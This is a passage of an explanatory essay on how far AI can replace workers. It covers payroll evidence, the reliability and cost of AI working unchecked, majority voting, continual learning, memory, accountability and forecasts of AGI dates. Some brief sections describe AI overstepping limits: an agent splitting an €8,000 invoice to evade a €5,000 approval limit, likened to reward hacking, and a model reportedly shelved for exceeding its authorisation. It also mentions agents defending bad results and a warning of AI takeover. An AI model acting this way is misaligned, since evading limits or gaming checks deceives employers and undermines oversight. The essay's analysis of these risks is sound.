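Automating the first task also makes her skill at the others more valuable. If she explains remedies 10% better, output rises by 0.1 before automation and by 0.19 afterwards. Output could rise even if the software were less than half as good as she was at checking accounts. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other like this, indices that add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

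The model overstates how much extra time improves work. Nobody can confirm a customer's address four times as well by spending all day on it, so real gains will be smaller than those in the table. The effect also occurs only when tasks depend on each other, and often they don't. Answering one customer's refund question well doesn't make it more valuable to settle another customer's fraud case. The O-ring account therefore fits the steps within one complaint much better than a whole queue of chats, which may be why Klarna could hand so many chats to AI. Screening mammograms are also independent of each other, and screening is where radiologists have come closest to leaving scans to software.

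### When the effect ends

The worker's value could rise for years and then disappear quite suddenly when software takes over the last task. In the example, software with a quality of 0.8 shouldn't get even the third task, because output would fall from 2.56 to 2.05. Once she spends the whole day on the last task, software would need a quality of 4 to match her. But an employer also saves her wages by automating that task, so it may accept worse work. Imas points out that a company with $10 million to spend on automating one task gains much more if that task is the only one keeping a worker employed.

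For the same reason, jobs with few tasks are more vulnerable. Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on most measures of exposure to AI. A long-haul driver mostly drives, while a consultant has to analyse data, persuade clients and coordinate a team.

Higher output per worker can also eliminate jobs well before every task is automated. If each complaints worker does 1.9 times as much work and demand rises only 20%, the company needs 63% as many workers (1.2 ÷ 1.9). Doctors ordered many more scans when scans became cheaper and faster, but few people will contact Klarna more often because it replies quickly, since most write only when something has gone wrong. This difference in demand may explain more of the contrast between the two occupations than any difference in how hard they are to automate.

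### The missing young workers

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, payroll data should show it, but so far the data show only slightly slower employment growth in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at the firms in the data grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

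Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and in customer service, employment fell for young workers but held steady or grew for older ones, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

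The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, much as Klarna shrank by not replacing people who left. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

AI is not the only possible explanation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several others:

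- Higher interest rates could have hurt the same occupations, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.
- Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, but the gap remains without those companies and without computer occupations.
- Remote work could have made it easier to send junior jobs abroad, but accounting for remote work doesn't remove the gap either.
- Exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging around the pandemic. By November 2022, however, exposed jobs were back to roughly their earlier relative position, and they have since fallen below it.

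Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much schooling each occupation requires, so part of it may reflect a weak market for graduates in general. That part could also reflect AI's effect on jobs that require more schooling, since language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring point the same way but depend more on the method of calculation. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap.

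Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 American job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). This count relies on what employers disclose. Some will keep quiet about AI, and others may blame it rather than admit that sales are poor. Even if the count is accurate, 100,000 cuts in six months is small in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month.

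## What an AI needs before it can work unchecked

Payroll records may show whether AI is replacing people, but individual cases are more informative about what keeps it from replacing more of them. Intelligence alone isn't enough, because even the Claude model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis worked under a mathematician's direction. An AI that works unchecked has to fail rarely enough for the stakes, as Waymo's cars do on ordinary streets. METR's 50% horizons can't show whether an AI meets that standard. It also has to repeat its successes, which GPT-5.5 did only about 80% of the time on one of Princeton's tests. Its work has to be usable, unlike an attractive picture of a bathroom that nobody could build. It has to learn from corrections and remember its own decisions, which the agents in Andon Labs' shops failed to do. It has to recognise when a task is beyond its ability, unlike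 the research agents that spent days defending a bad result. It must also stay within the limits its employer sets. Someone has to answer for its mistakes, which is one reason hospitals still need radiologists.

### How much reliability is enough

An AI doesn't have to be as accurate as the person it replaces if it is cheap and its mistakes do little harm. Suppose a person costs H per task and fails with probability q, while the AI costs a and fails with probability f. Each failure that nobody catches in time costs the employer L. On average, the person costs H + qL per task and the AI costs a + fL, so the AI is cheaper when

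f < q + (H − a) / L

The table shows the result if the person costs $100 and fails 2% of the time, and the AI costs $5. The examples are only illustrations.

| Loss from an undetected failure | Example | AI is cheaper if it fails less often than |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | A product description that someone has to rewrite | 49.5% |
| $10,000 | A wrong price in a quote | 2.95% |
| $1 million | A mistake in the design of a roof | 2.0095% |

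The saving in wages matters a great deal in the first row but hardly at all in the last, where even a free AI would raise the figure only to 2.01%. Falling prices will therefore do little to bring AI into dangerous or expensive work. The accounts clerk's job is nearer the bottom of the table than it might seem. If each payment takes €1 worth of her time and a payment to a thief loses €40,000, even a free AI could make only one more mistake than she does in every 40,000 payments.

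The formula leaves out checking. A person who made a million-dollar mistake in one task out of fifty would cost her employer $20,000 a task, so the employer would pay someone to check her work. If the checker caught nine failures in ten, the average loss per failure would fall to $100,000. But if the AI's work got the same check, the AI would no longer be working unchecked, and it could still fail no more than about 2.1% of the time.

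The formula also uses only the average number of failures, which leaves out whether they happen all at once. An AI that makes 10,000 payments a day and gets 2% wrong might make about 200 mistakes every day, which a company could plan for. It might instead make none for 49 days and get all 10,000 wrong on the fiftieth, which could bankrupt the company. Clerks rarely all make the same mistake at once, but copies of a program can, as Waymo's recalls showed.

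Finally, the formula ignores blame. It treats L as a loss that the employer bears in full, though customers often bear some of it.

### Reducing errors by voting

A developer can make a model more reliable by running it several times on each step and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. In earlier tests, leading models nearly always failed with more than about six disks.

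The researchers used a separate run of the model for each move. The run receives the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps repeating the step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each run is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the chance of getting all s steps right is

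1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)ˢ

If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and repeats each step until one answer leads by three votes, it has a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99% and takes slightly more than four runs per step on average. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a lead of five would be enough for about a hundred million steps.

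In the experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that made roughly one mistake in a thousand moves, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle, but they wanted to know whether language models could carry out a very long plan.

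The method depends on very small steps, because two runs can easily agree on one move but will hardly ever agree on a thousand in a row. By the researchers' formulas, the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much if each run had to make a thousand moves instead of one. In the experiment, the researchers counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly. That works for moving a disk, but two good replies to an angry customer will never match word for word. Another model could judge whether the replies mean the same thing, but it might make mistakes too.

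The work also has to divide into steps that can be done separately. For the Towers of Hanoi, the information needed for each run fits in a short prompt, and the researchers supplied the strategy. In most jobs, nobody provides a list of steps, and the right next step may depend on something a customer said months earlier. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models split up the task themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They say it is an open question which important problems can't be split up this way.

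Lastly, the errors in different runs have to be independent. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But if a model misreads an instruction the same way in 60% of runs, requiring a lead of four votes reduces its chance of being right from 40% to 16%. Voting could fail this way even on supplier payments, which seem well suited to it because each is small and has a definite answer. A convincing e-mail from a thief with "new bank details" might lead every run to approve the payment, and the unanimous vote would make it look safer.

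### Learning on the job

A new employee might also pay the thief, but she would probably do it only once. *Continual learning* means getting better at a job through experience and retaining the improvement. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that AI's lack of continual learning is a huge obstacle to replacing workers. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They were mediocre at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, even though these are short, language-only tasks. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and improved.

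Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The first student plays until she makes a mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes notes for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. Patel found that a model could pick up his taste during a session, after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but lost it by the next session. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

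Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply appears in a copy of the essay from Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), thinks the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. He says people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning trains models in much the same way. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but are improving at both. He also suspects that a little extra training would fix models' failures on the podcast tasks, and that agents fail at most useful work for other reasons, such as getting confused. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning* that even models that never learned on the job would transform the economy, because companies would reorganise work around what the models can do.

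Mowshowitz makes a good point about the economy, but it doesn't show that a model could do an existing job by itself. Prominent researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still doubts that AIs can do whole jobs as well as people if they have to rely on written notes between sessions.

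### Notes, retraining and a five-level exam

Many of the methods published in 2026 rely on written notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent a store of short rules that it could search and add to, without changing the model itself. The agent handled 97 simulated requests to a bank, governed by about 700 policy documents, and tried each request four times. Using Mistral Large, an openly available model, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often with the notes as without them when it learned only whether it had succeeded. When it also received the correct actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

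These are useful gains, but the agent met the same 97 requests each time, so it partly learned the answers. Even so, with corrections Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved without notes. With success-or-failure feedback alone, it failed about 12% of the time on requests it had solved on the previous attempt. Tablan and colleagues also sell memory software. Their most encouraging result is that each model did better with notes written by the other, which suggests that one agent's experience could help a whole company. Notes can also do harm when an agent applies them to the wrong task, so *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) makes the agent decide which tasks each written skill is for.

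The alternative is to keep training the model itself. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) did this while an agent was in use, by training repeatedly on stored examples of its experience. On the task tested, what the agent learned carried over to new situations better than when the experience was put in the prompt, and the agent forgot less. According to the Russian business site Inc., a start-up called Trajectory already sells automatic retraining based on feedback from a customer's staff.

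New training can damage what a model has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Google researchers have proposed periods of "sleep" to prevent this. During sleep, a model stops taking requests and moves what it has recently learned into newly added parts of its network, leaving the old parts unchanged (DonanımHaber, *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, recommends testing every updated version on old and new tasks before using it.

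That advice reveals a conflict between learning and reliability. A system that retrains every night changes slightly each time, so last month's tests may no longer apply to it. To be 95% confident that each new version fails less than 1% of the time, a company would need to run about 300 test tasks every day without a failure. People also change with experience, but they rarely lose a skill overnight.

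*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) provides the best measurement of learning across assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each consisting of five assignments for the same role. In one task, an engineer maintaining an older processor design lists the bug fixes in newer versions, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets them past a security review and writes a notice for customers. Each assignment draws on the ones before. To pass an assignment and reach the next, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items.

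Claude Opus 5, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, did best, passing 47.7% of the levels and completing all five in 23.3% of tasks. An agent with a steady 75% chance of passing each level would score about the same. Either Opus 5 learned little from the early levels, or it learned about enough to make up for the later ones being harder. The scores alone can't show which. They also don't measure the effect of retraining, because the model didn't change during the test.

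### Memory over months

An agent needs a good memory even if it doesn't improve, as Luna's forgotten attendance policy showed. In a long session, the scaffold usually replaces older text with a summary, a process called *compaction*. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the agent was supposed to follow. Patel saw the same thing on a small scale when Claude Code undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

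Small losses add up over a long job. Suppose an agent summarises its session every half hour of an eight-hour day, and each summary has a 99.9% chance of retaining a certain rule. The chance that the rule is still in the summary is about 71% after a month of 21 working days and about 2% after a year of 250.

thezvi quotes a user's advice to think about what information and tools you would need to do the job if you had just woken up with no memory. Important rules could go in a file that the agent never summarises, but the agent would still have to look at the file. Luna's policy was already in storage, and the agent didn't look for it until someone told it to. The scaffold could load every rule at the start of every task, if there weren't too many. It could also force a search at certain moments, like the compulsory price check in Project Vend, if someone can foresee those moments. Even then,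 an agent may find last year's refund policy and miss the one that replaced it.

Memory tests often measure only whether an agent can recall a fact from an earlier conversation. Luna would probably have passed, since it found the policy when asked. A better test would check whether an agent given a rule in January applied it in June without a reminder.

### Knowing when to ask

An employer gains more from an agent that passes doubtful tasks to a person if the agent picks those tasks well. In the $10,000 row of the table, an AI that fails 5 tasks in every 100 fails too often to work alone. Suppose it can pick out 10 of those 100 tasks, including 4 of the 5 it would fail, and pass them to a person. It would then fail 1 of the 90 tasks it does itself.

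| Who does the 100 tasks | Expected cost, including losses |
|---|---|
| A person | $30,000 |
| The AI, without asking for help | $50,500 |
| The AI, asking about 10 tasks at random | $48,500 |
| The AI, asking about 10 well-chosen tasks | $13,500 |

Good judgement about when to ask therefore turns a system that costs far more than a person into one that costs less than half as much, without making it any better at the tasks themselves. But the judgement has to be very precise. At these prices, the AI should hand over a task when its chance of failing is above 3%, and a rating of "fairly confident" is too coarse to separate a 2% risk from a 6% risk. Researchers at Princeton found that models had improved much more at matching their average confidence to their average success rate than at telling their good answers from their bad ones.

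*Continual Learning Exam* provides indirect evidence that agents have trouble finding their own mistakes. In one version, agents that failed a level were told which broad category of requirement they had missed and then tried again. The median gain was only 5.3 percentage points. Some agents may have found the fault but couldn't fix it, but any that couldn't find it with a hint probably wouldn't have noticed it on their own.

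Asking too often is also a problem, because a person who has to answer a question about every receipt might as well do the accounts herself. Patel says people would like a tax agent that collects the receipts, writes to anyone who hasn't sent an invoice, and asks for approval only on doubtful expenses. Greenblatt's reply suggests that the ability to judge when to ask will come with better self-assessment, which agents also need in order to learn. But developers will have to train for it, because an agent rewarded only for finished work has little incentive to stop and ask.

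### Keeping to what was authorised

Suppose the accounts clerk may approve payments of up to €5,000, and an €8,000 invoice is due. An agent in her place could evade the limit by splitting the invoice into two payments of €4,000. The supplier would get the right amount on time, so a test that checked only the result would count this as a success. The break-even formula wouldn't account for the evasion either. Splitting the payment is much like the reward hacking in METR's tests.

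More capable models don't necessarily stay within their limits more reliably. Princeton researchers found that newer models broke far fewer of an airline's rules than older ones. But Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Both findings could be true of the same model, since it may follow familiar rules more carefully and also be better at getting around obstacles that no rule covers.

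An employer can enforce some limits without relying on the model's good behaviour. Bank software can refuse any payment over €5,000 and add up payments to the same supplier, and an agent without the password can't open the payroll. These limits still apply after compaction, whereas an agent might exceed a limit in its instructions because a summary left it out. Meyerson and colleagues point out that splitting work into tiny steps also helps, because each run sees and can affect very little, and it would be harder for separate runs to work together on something harmful.

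But a worker with very little authority can't do much of the job. If a shopkeeper needs permission for every refund, someone has to be available to give it. Software also can't enforce a vague limit, such as an instruction to be generous to good customers but not foolish. Such instructions are common at work, and people mostly understand them.

### Someone who answers for mistakes

An accounts clerk who pays a thief may lose her job if she was careless, and knowing this makes her more careful. An AI agent that makes the same mistake can write an explanation and contact the bank, but it can't pay compensation, and dismissing it wouldn't punish anyone.

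The company that uses an AI can take responsibility instead, as Air Canada had to for its chatbot. This is simple and seems fair, since the company chose the system and benefits from it, but the company often bears only part of the loss. If a mistake costs a customer $10,000 but costs the company only $200 on average because it rarely gets sued, the break-even formula shows that the company would save money even with an AI that failed 49% of the time. For customers' sake, it shouldn't use one that fails more than 2.95% of the time.

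Blame can also make employers too cautious. A manager whose employee makes a mistake can say that she hired a qualified person and supervised him properly. If the same mistake by an AI would get her fired, she may reject an AI that makes fewer mistakes than the employee.

Insurance could spread the losses, but an insurer needs a record of past claims to set a price. Waymo has such a record from hundreds of millions of miles of driving. An office agent may have handled a company's accounts for only a few weeks before a new model replaces it. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. For the most serious decisions, society may also want to hold a person responsible, for reasons unrelated to money. A patient may want a doctor who can explain why she missed a tumour, even if software misses fewer.

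### Whether current methods can supply what is missing

Two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that models are now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field. He described the remaining work as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). By plumbing he seems to mean connecting models to the data and tools they need.

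Wang points out that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Those problems take more intellectual ability than most engineers or business people need in their daily work, yet o3 couldn't do their jobs. Over the next two years, developers supplied knowledge and context that the models had lacked, and the models became very good at programming and cybersecurity. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as concluding that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". He expects the same to happen in research, since AI research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

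Several of the cases support Wang's argument. SimonMed's X-ray model found many more lung nodules after training on the company's own scans, and agents did better on freelance projects once they had the right software. But his step from mathematics to AI research assumes that a model that can do a harder task can also do an easier one, and AI capabilities are too uneven for that. Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research papers but still chose poor experiments, and no one has shown that a lack of the right tools or data was the cause.

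Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks something more basic is missing. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so whatever an agent has learned will always be an approximation that needs updating. On this view, training a model once and then freezing it can't work for long, however much data goes into it. Sutton believes that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by a method he has helped develop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, so they have as much commercial interest in their view as Wang has in his.

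The two sides disagree less about what models lack than about how they could acquire it. Wang's "know-how", for example, includes what Patel's editors learned about his audience. AI companies can teach a model Excel or web browsing in advance, because millions of offices use them in similar ways, and much current training does this. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asks why companies would bother with this training if a system that learned like a person were close, since it could pick up Excel at work. The companies may want to sell something useful in the meantime. His argument is stronger for knowledge specific to one office, such as which supplier always sends its invoices twice. No AI company will build a training course for that, so the agent has to learn it on the job, from notes or by retraining.

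AI built with current methods might also be able to invent the methods that replace them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also replied to Patel's 2025 essay, accepts that AI still lacks flexible learning on the job. He expects AI to speed up AI research so much that researchers would soon find a way to add it. In that case, Sutton could be right about the method and Wang about the result. But AI would first have to do most of the research, and the agents that have tried open-ended research so far were poor at learning from their failed experiments.

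## When researchers expect it, and why they disagree

Researchers can give dates 69 years apart when asked two questions that seem to mean the same thing. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (which it calls high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

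Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better should be able to do every occupation too. Jobs also include responsibility, but that is a less likely reason for the later dates people gave for occupations, because the survey told them to ignore anything that depends on being human, such as serving on a jury. The order of the questions is a more likely reason. The occupations question came after several about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and one that asked people to name an occupation machines would take over late. Someone who has just been thinking about a specific job, such as midwife, will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract, and it isn't obvious whose judgment is better.

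The answers also change quickly. The date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. AI Impacts published another update in 2026 that puts it at 2042, but it collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 and before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an AI helped to write.

People also use "timelines" to refer to different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes between when someone builds a certain kind of AI, when that AI changes the physical world, and when people can no longer alter the course of events. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November of a "material risk" that AI would take over within 6 to 12 months. Someone could agree that this risk exists and still expect no takeover before 2035.

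Wesney (2026) argues in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* that most disputes about dates come from different definitions of AGI. This is partly right, but some forecasters who define it in much the same way still disagree by decades.

### The main forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest forecast, uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up the AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all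 white-collar work.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Better-than-even chance before 2028 | |
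| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 | |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI passes a harder set | October 2032 | |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation of work | Median 2040 | |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | HLMI | 50% chance by 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

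Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and nearly 2,000 people had answered each of these questions. Its harder set of tests includes a long conversation with judges trying to identify the machine, and assembling a model car from a kit. The car task requires a robot, so the four-year gap between the two dates partly reflects how long forecasters expect progress in robotics to take.

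The last row shows when forecasters expect AGI if it arrives before 2100. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when it would arrive if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. An expert who holds both views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so her unconditional median is later. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a conditional median of 2047.

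Different definitions don't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The AI Futures Project's second milestone requires AI to beat the top experts. The institute's milestone requires AI to beat only a very good professional, though in every such occupation instead of virtually all. Yet the institute's experts expect their milestone more than 20 years later.

### Extending a line

The simplest way to forecast a date is to extend a trend. The AI Futures Project's original model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for an Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People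 also disagree about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate or at an increasing one.

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in 40 months, to roughly eight years of full-time work. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

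and the horizon is infinite at the end of them. This is less absurd than it sounds, because someone who can finish a four-year project can probably finish an eight-year one without learning much that is new. But after the first year the horizon would have grown 8-fold on the first assumption and about 10-fold on the second. METR's measurements are far too noisy to distinguish between them, and by the time anyone could, the forecast would be of little use.

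In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore added a method that uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They extrapolate uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, then 3, 5 and 9 with each further doubling. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but measuring it usually relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

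Naam objects that the horizon line starts far too high. He estimates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By contrast, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

As Naam concedes, a low starting point matters less than it might seem, because even a 100-fold error is only about seven doublings. The growth rate matters much more. An agent that starts at 16 minutes needs about five doublings to reach an eight-hour day, which would happen in mid-2028 if the horizon doubled every four months. But in the earlier rough calculation from OpenAI's published averages, the 80% horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. At that rate, reaching an eight-hour day would take almost ten years.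 Seven months of data from one company can't support a forecast of either 2028 or 2036.

### Modelling the speed-up of AI research

The second method is to model how much AI speeds up its own development. This modeling led the AI Futures Project to change its dates in November, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. The company combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into one index. The index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI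 was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. Attributing 80% of a 0.9 increase over that level to AI gives this figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They consider this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

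| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's *research taste*, its ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research that AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of self-improving software by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
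| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods start from the same year or so of data about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's pace since October 2025 turns out to be unusual, nearly all of them will be wrong in the same direction.

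The February date deserves particular caution because it comes from a small and extreme minority of the model's simulations. The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. In a typical simulation that they kept, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor choice of experiments in the shadow evaluations, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have better taste. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

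A very surprising measurement is also some evidence that the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is really this large. If it is, METR will report it 80% of the time. If it isn't, METR will report it by mistake 10% of the time. The forecaster should then believe the report with probability

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

These error rates are made up. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence, including what the companies say about themselves. They considered whether their model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion about why.

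Others draw different lessons from the same report. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

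Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have revised their forecasts months sooner, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing. He also thinks some have now revised theirs too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

### Economic trends

Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. He puts more weight on the economy than on benchmarks. In Epoch AI's discussion of AGI timelines, he argued that AGI would take 30 to 35 years or more, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about whether acting sensibly over long periods is a much harder problem than answering hard questions.

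Erdil also argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that AI's new abilities have come with huge increases in computing power, which can't continue at the recent rate for long. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it reaches $243 billion after five years and about $2.2 trillion after seven. At some point investors will stop paying, unless AI is already earning enough to justify the expense. Better algorithms could make up for some of the slower growth in spending.

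Full automation includes physical work, which economic trends suggest will be automated much later. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can already do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

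Prices may fall faster than that. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) reports that one Chinese company's humanoid robots became 72% cheaper in two years. Two more years at that rate would bring the price down to about 8% of the original. The same article says experts expect the first million humanoids in American homes in 5 to 15 years. But robots also have to do the work well, and they are only now becoming dependable at single chores. The French start-up Gobano claims that its robot, which was built to fold towels, did so for 18 hours with a success rate of 99.5%, at 68% of a human worker's speed, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*.

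### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

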